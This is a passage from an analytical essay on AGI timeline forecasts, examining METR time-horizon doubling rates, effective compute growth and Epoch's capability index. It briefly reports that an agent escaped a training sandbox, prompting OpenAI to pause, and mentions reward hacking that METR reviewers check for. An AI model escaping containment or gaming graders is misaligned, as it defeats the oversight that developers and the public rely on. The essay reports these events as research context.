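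Together, these rates imply that effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about 11-fold a year (4 × 2^(12/8)). At that rate, the largest training runs would have a little over twice as much effective compute in March 2027 as in November 2026, about 25 times as much by March 2028, and about 1,800 times as much by the end of 2029. A 2030 date therefore depends heavily on continued growth in computing power, while an early 2027 date depends on it very little. If Anthropic's earliest date holds, the model that meets it will probably be closely related to one the company already has.

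Another assumption is that AI will keep improving after it reaches the level of the best humans. Chess programs passed that level long ago, and the researchers looked for a principled reason why other abilities should stop there and found none. Whether a forecast needs this assumption depends more on its definition of AGI than on its year. Legg's minimal AGI and Exceptional AGI, which performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, could both exist even if AI could never beat the very best people. Amodei's fuller version of powerful AI does need the assumption, because it has to exceed the most capable humans at anything they do through a computer.

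Shah and colleagues also assume rough continuity: general ability won't jump suddenly unless computing power, data or research effort does. They found only a few cases in which a larger model went from guessing on a task to getting more than 90% of it right, and in the two they describe, training computation had grown about tenfold or more. Extrapolating a trend requires continuity, but the 2030 date doesn't depend on it, since a sudden jump would make AGI arrive sooner. Continuity does make the earliest dates less likely. If effective compute only doubles by March 2027, a leap to Nobel-level work in most disciplines by then is unlikely.

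The last assumption is only that AI could plausibly speed up its own development. In the simplest model the paper discusses, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the quality of AI software, *A*, grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort achieves, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it, and progress accelerates without limit. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The best data come from computer chess, where one study estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out experiments, which use scarce chips, so it probably makes acceleration look too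 easy. Without such acceleration, AGI could still arrive by 2030, but the 2027 and 2028 dates would be very hard to meet.

### Counting the doublings

Time horizons are the easiest trend to turn into a date. If they double at a steady rate, then

doublings needed = log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

time needed = doublings needed × doubling time

Suppose the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and that AGI requires one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). The doubling time is harder to choose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but about three and a half months for models released in 2024. At the faster rate, 5.6 doublings would take about 20 months,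 until mid-2028. At the slower rate, they would take a little over three years, until early 2030.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeed at almost all of them, so long horizons are hard to measure. OpenAI's figures on its own research point to a much shorter horizon. Its agents needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, which suggests that the longest tasks they can complete unaided half the time take only a few hours. Starting from three hours, the horizon would need 9.4 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, which would happen in late 2029 at the fast rate and in 2032 at the slow one.

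These examples also require success only half the time, which is a low standard for an employee. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that gap stays the same, requiring 80% success adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, which would take eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

| 50% horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours at 50% | Reaches 2,000 hours at 80% |
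|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 40 hours | 7 months | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 3 hours | 3.6 months | Late 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 3 hours | 7 months | Spring 2032 | Late 2033 |

Dividing the months left before a stated date by the number of doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours gives the doubling time that the date requires. The next table shows this doubling time for the latest reading of each date.

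| Stated date | Months from November 2026 | Doubling time needed from 40 hours | The same, at 80% reliability | Doubling time needed from 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web post: March 2027 | 4 | 0.7 months | 0.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Legg, minimal AGI: end of 2027 | 13 | 2.3 months | 1.6 months | 1.4 months |
| OpenAI's automated researcher: March 2028 | 16 | 2.8 months | 2.0 months | 1.7 months |
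| Amodei's June 2026 statement: mid-2028 | 19 | 3.4 months | 2.4 months | 2.0 months |
| Hassabis: October 2029 | 35 | 6.2 months | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| Shah and colleagues: end of 2029 | 37 | 6.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.9 months |

Anthropic's date would require the horizon to double every three weeks, several times faster than any rate METR has reported. The other dates before 2029 require at least the recent fast pace, even if the starting point is 40 hours. The two dates in late 2029 require a pace only slightly faster than the long-run average if the starting point is 40 hours, but if it is three hours, they require the fast pace to last another three years.

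### What horizon counts as AGI

A single target does not suit every date. OpenAI's automated researcher, for example, will work under human supervision, so it may not need to handle a year-long project alone.

Kwa and colleagues chose a much shorter target for their own forecast, one month of work (167 hours). They noted that new employees often begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI with this horizon might learn what it needs about a workplace as a new colleague would. They also cited researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would beat humans at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Their extrapolation from early 2025 gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031.

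With this target, OpenAI's goal looks much easier to meet. A 40-hour horizon is only 2.1 doublings short of 167 hours, which AI would reach in mid-2027 at the fast rate and in early 2028 at the slow one, both before the March 2028 deadline. Starting from a three-hour horizon, AI would need 5.8 doublings and would miss the deadline by about five months even at the fast rate. Meeting this goal therefore depends more on the current horizon than on how quickly it doubles.

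The starting horizon matters more for OpenAI's date than it usually does in such forecasts, because the target is close and the two estimates of the present horizon differ by a factor of 13. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, doubling the doubling time delayed the projected date by 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon delayed it by only 0.6 years.

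A time horizon also depends on whose working time it is measured against. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If that ratio held for longer projects, a year of a newcomer's work might take someone who knew the project well only three to ten weeks. A 2,000-hour horizon measured against newcomers would therefore be a much smaller achievement than one measured against people who knew the project well.

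Even specialists who work with time horizons have revised their targets. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, in effect deciding that a given horizon indicated more practical ability than he had thought. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported no such change for the project's other forecasters, and the estimate was only for automated coding, which falls well short of AGI. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expressed doubt that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

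AGI would have no finite time horizon, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because no task would be too long for it. The 2,000-hour target is useful for comparing dates, but a system could reach it on software tasks and still be far from AGI.

### If the trend bends upward

A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If AGI does arrive, therefore, the trend must at some point become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then *n* doublings take

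*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this total approaches 10*d*, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10*d* months. That happens in November 2029 if the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and in September 2032 if it takes seven.

A superexponential trend brings the date forward most when the target is far away. At the fast rate, AI would reach 2,000 hours from a 40-hour start in March 2028, about four months sooner than on a steady trend. From a three-hour start, it would get there in October 2028, 11 months sooner. At the slow rate from three hours, it would get there in mid-2030 instead of spring 2032, almost two years sooner. Superexponential growth would therefore make Hassabis's date considerably easier to meet, but could not put AI on pace for Anthropic's, which is too soon for the effect to build up.

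The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will bend, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. It measures the bend against effective compute instead of calendar time. A horizon that grows faster with each unit of effective compute could still double at a steady rate on the calendar if effective compute grew more slowly.

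Kwa and colleagues named several things that could change the pace. Developers had recently begun training models specifically to work as agents, which might speed up progress for years or give it a single boost. Limits on computing power would slow progress somewhat. Using AI to do research would speed it up, and they thought this effect would probably become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours. Models have already reached that point if their horizon is 40 hours, but are several doublings away if it is three hours.

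### Which dates need which trends

Every date requires horizons to keep growing and reliability to improve with them. AI must also extend its success on verifiable tasks, such as code that has to pass tests, to judgment tasks, which have no quick or clear check. OpenAI's automated researcher needs this as much as AGI does, since advancing a field means deciding which questions are worth pursuing. Every date except the one for the automated researcher also requires AI to improve well beyond software. METR's measurements are weak evidence of that broader improvement because they come almost entirely from software and research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues expected different horizons in fields such as law and computational biology.

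For the dates in 2027 and 2028 to hold, either the fast doubling rate has to continue or improve, or AI has to speed up AI research enough to shorten the doubling time. In practice these may be the same thing, because AI-driven research could sustain the fast rate. Legg's minimal AGI is a partial exception. It may not need a 2,000-hour horizon, because most of the tasks that people typically perform take much less than a year, but it does require AI to be competent at a very wide range of work.

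Dates around 2030 do not require this acceleration if the present horizon is close to 40 hours. They depend more on computing power continuing to grow for several years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that growth to slow, which would affect dates around 2030 much more than dates in early 2027.

Revenue and the reception of new models affect the dates only indirectly. None of the developers' definitions of AGI includes sales, and a model that disappoints the public might still be very good at research. But the growth in computing power that Shah and colleagues describe would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They expected developers' willingness to pay to depend on whether each new model showed that more computing power still brought gains. A run of poor models could therefore delay AGI by making investors more cautious. The delay would mostly affect the dates around 2030, because a company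 needs years to turn new investment into data centers.

### Nobody slows down

All these calculations, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, assume that developers go as fast as they can. But in November the project's Lifland and colleagues also argued that developers should slow down, because companies are not on track to make such powerful AI safe. The project's forecast is partly a warning about what will happen if nobody acts on it.

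Many people inside the companies want at least the option of slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They thought those tools did not yet exist and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

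On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

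In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair for now, because the proposed limit has no number or enforcement and so doesn't restrict anyone. But Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, so at least one developer has been willing to stop for a while without an agreement.

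If developers agree on limits, the effect on each date will depend on how it defines AGI. The proposal concerns how far AI may exceed people, so it might allow minimal AGI but block Amodei's country of geniuses. However, Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so a developer whose models were hard to monitor might have to stop before they matched people at most work. A pause would also affect earlier dates more, since three months would rule out Anthropic's early 2027 date almost entirely but use up less than a tenth of the time left before the end of 2029.

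## The length of tasks AI can complete

All the dates before 2029 require time horizons to keep doubling at least as fast as they have since 2024. The estimate of that rate, and how much confidence it deserves, depend on how METR calculates it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes almost an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. A computer can score all of them.

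METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. (METR's own staff timed the shortest ones.) The professionals had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would (for times of two and eight hours, it is four hours rather than five). METR excludes failed attempts from this calculation. On tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated one.

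Agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's more recent work. On tasks with a sliding score, the agent has to roughly match the human experts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, several reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking (getting the mark without doing the task) and correct the scores.

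The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the ratio is 1 and *p* is one half for any β. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

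Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A β of about 1 fits both figures, which makes *p* roughly *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). The model's chance of success is then 80% on a 15-minute task (59 ÷ 74) and 20% on a four-hour task (59 ÷ 299). The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

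Task length is a useful measure of AI capability only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. This was generally true of METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in how often models completed a task. Kwa and colleagues suggested that agents fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step. Their sample of failed runs fits this explanation. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only two of 32 failures, though in half of them it gave up or submitted an answer too early.

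### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

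Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw at the rate the fitted curve predicts. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but a user who learns which tasks an agent can handle may do much better than 50%.

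METR's tasks are mostly technical, suited to someone new to the project, and tidier than most paid work, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job with eight-hour days. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was novel or required real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success fell by about eight percentage points for each additional point of messiness, after adjusting for task length.

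Messier tasks are harder for AI, but AI was improving at them just as quickly as at tidier ones. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates on both the messier and the tidier tasks rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023. So messiness could make a horizon much shorter without changing its doubling time. It is uncertain whether this holds for work much messier than the tasks METR tested.

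### From four minutes to a work week

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 213 days. The researchers had first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more, and later added very short tasks to extend the trend back to GPT-2. The longer tasks alone, with models released since 2023, gave a doubling time of 191 days, so the result didn't depend much on that addition.

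GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on this first set of tasks, up from the previous record of one hour and 50 minutes, held by xAI's Grok 4. The 80% record rose from 20 minutes to 25, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed about three months later and reached four hours and 49 minutes. The apparent pace of progress can go from slow to very fast between one release and the next, which is a good reason to fit a trend to many models.

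In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, which had only a small effect. METR's estimates of the doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer figure |
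|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run doubling time did not change, although METR had to reuse its old measurements for the models before GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 fell by 34 days, mostly because of the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The 34-day change gives some idea of how precise these estimates are.

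The next table gives METR's figures for Time Horizon 1.1, together with the press figure for GPT-6 Astra on a newer set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
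| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | – |

The intervals get much wider toward the bottom of the table. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than 12 times the lower. That is a gap of about three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. The interval is so wide because few tasks were left that the model could not do. Still, Cotra notes that the model solved 14 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

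The last model METR added to its old chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had also published no horizons at that point for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the chart was never a complete record of the best AI available.

METR's new chart appeared on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. METR also added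 more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse than people on these.

Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth each year. The work-week figure presumably assumes METR's usual 50% success rate. If GPT-6 Astra's success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about seven hours, less than one working day.

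The original paper's headline figure was a doubling every seven months, but both news reports say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is much closer to the rate that METR later found for models released since 2023. That recent pace is nearly twice the long-run average, but a reader of these reports might conclude that the pace has barely changed since METR began.

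### Guessed human times

METR knows least about the human times for its longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In the original study, researchers estimated rather than measured the time for about one task in eight. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% in Time Horizon 1.1, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November 2026 set are also estimates. Timing people properly would mean hiring several experts for a week or more per task, many of whom would fail.

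*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, is the most direct test of how much bad estimates of task length could affect METR's results. METR's calculation treats the length of each task as exactly known. The reanalysis instead allows for the small number of people who attempted each task, for those who failed, and for tasks whose times were guesses. It then calculates how these uncertainties affect the horizons and the doubling time.

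The horizon estimates were fairly fragile. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gave up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

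The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every task's length by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any single model.

However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule this out. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. Task times that were estimated rather than measured could bias the result in either direction. People who have never done a week-long task from start to finish might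 badly overestimate or underestimate how long it takes, and nobody has checked enough of these estimates to know which is more common.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which could be wrong even if the human times were perfectly accurate. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend to fit the data.

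The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

To check that they had found a real feature of the data, the statisticians fitted their curves to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every group. Their best estimates were more accurate than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for several of these the new horizon fell outside METR's original confidence interval. For the strongest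 models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

This helps explain an odd result in Time Horizon 1.1. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed its tasks. Both figures lie within the flat stretch, where a slight change in success rates can change a horizon a lot. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 partly because GPT-4's horizons fell, so the 131-day estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

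But the flat stretch cannot explain the growth since February 2025, because the best models had already reached an hour by then, and their later progress took place where the relationship is close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without using hours. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of how models have improved on these tasks, even where the hours on its vertical axis are misleading.

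Gregory Lewis argues more radically in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that benchmark scores may show only which of two models is better, not how much better. A small gain in score might reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether progress is accelerating, because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The time a task takes humans is a better scale than most, because an hour means something outside the test. But the flat stretch shows that Lewis's worry is justified for at least part of METR's range.

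Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than those in the old set should follow the same straight line. If difficulty for AI levels off again beyond 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the underlying models. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep improving at the same rate. Extending the trend to 2,000-hour tasks assumes that neither happens.

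How long a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to AI success outside software. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels. But human time had little connection with AI success on tasks that involved understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant work. Even a carefully measured time horizon would be of little use in such fields.

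### Why the pace picked up

Reinforcement learning is the most likely single explanation for the faster rate since 2024. It has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behavior led to success. It works best when a computer can check the result, as it can for code and mathematics. A computer can also check the results of METR's tasks, so they favor the skills that this training improves most.

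Other measures fit this explanation. The research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of AI ability, and the three that showed one were mostly about programming and mathematics. It found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasized. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the data on that test are too sparse to support much of a conclusion, and that the speed-up found elsewhere may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

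The effect of reinforcement learning has been gradual so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments for a much bigger jump, to horizons of perhaps eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and that no new training run had produced a very large leap.

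If reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, the pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post that appeared after Time Horizon 1.1, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training computation, it gets a one-time 50-fold increase on top of any growth in the total. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total, which has been growing about fourfold a year.

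The argument is plausible, but METR's figures had not shown the predicted slowdown by November 2026. Developers may not have reached the limit yet, or something else, most obviously AI's own help with research, may have begun to speed up progress as reinforcement learning contributed less. METR's time horizons can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict roughly the same trend so far.

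### Whether the exponential has held

Horizons have grown exponentially for more than seven years, although not at a constant rate. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Until it does, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

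Doubling times estimated from a single year are very unreliable, and estimates over longer periods are safer. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 104 days and Greenblatt got about 185, although both used results from METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the best models reached 40 hours by November 2026, that is 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 3.9 months. This rough calculation uses only the first and last points, and its result is close to the 3.6 months reported in coverage of METR's update.

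It also shows how much an error in the estimated length of the longest tasks would matter. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are twice the true length, the true horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 4.9 months. If they are half the true length, the horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is 3.3 months. The old seven-month doubling time could have continued only if the best models' true horizon is now eight hours, a fifth of what METR found. An error that large is possible for one model on the old tasks, but it would be strange for the error to grow at just the rate needed to look like a faster trend.

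The past year's data alone are less conclusive. The time horizon rose from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours and 20 minutes to 40 hours in 12 months, which implies a doubling every 4.1 months. But if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, about 12 hours, the doubling time was seven months, and if it was at the bottom, 3.1 months. The recent data therefore can't rule out a slowdown that began in late 2025, though nothing in them suggests one.

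The evidence supports a doubling time of three to five months since early 2025, with a best guess just under four. A doubling time of seven months still fits the whole period since 2019, and it is a reasonable forecast for anyone who thinks the recent pace is temporary. The doubling time shows no clear sign of getting shorter, since Kwa and colleagues already found one of about 3.6 months for the models of 2024. Reaching a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2027 would require a doubling every 2.3 months, which is faster than any rate METR has measured on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found about that rate on SWE-bench Verified, but they attributed it to annotators underestimating how long the easiest tasks take people.

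## Benchmark scores and the reception of GPT-5

METR's time horizons come from one organization's tasks, mostly in software, so they are stronger evidence if other measures agree. Benchmarks cover many more subjects, but Epoch AI finds that they tend to become saturated within one to three years. A test that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is usually too easy for today's models, so no single test can show whether progress has slowed since then.

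### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. A model doesn't need results on all 41, and few have them. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, a third model that shares tests with both can link them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write, sets out the method. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

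expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A computer fits the values for all the models and tests together, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A test counts as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it, so nobody has to judge its difficulty.

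Epoch AI then scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The curve also shows why saturation misleads people. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 would score 12%, and one with an ECI of 150 would score 50%. The next ten points would raise the score to 88%, but ten more would raise it only to 98%. Someone watching only this test would think that progress had nearly stopped, although capability had risen at a steady rate.

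### When the pace changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures.

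The size and date of the change depend on where the analysis starts. An earlier analysis used data back to December 2021 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. The newer analysis starts with GPT-4, a large advance that other models did not improve on by much for more than a year, which probably makes the early trend look flatter. Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. The best overall was a pair of straight lines separated by a one-off jump for reasoning models, with the second line rising two to three times as fast as the first. However, Epoch AI could not rule out several curves that keep accelerating.

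Models without reasoning had also begun to improve faster, so reasoning probably wasn't the whole cause. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the best score rose by only 2.6 points. Over the next nine and a half months, up to GPT-4.5, the best score among models without reasoning rose by another 8.8 points. This favors the earlier date for the speed-up, which also makes AI's help with research an unlikely cause, since models were of little use to researchers in early 2024.

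In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, some people suspected a second acceleration. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest sign of one. The next table compares record-setting models with the straight line Epoch AI fitted to data from September 2024 to June 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | Straight-line trend on that date |
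|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 (projected) |

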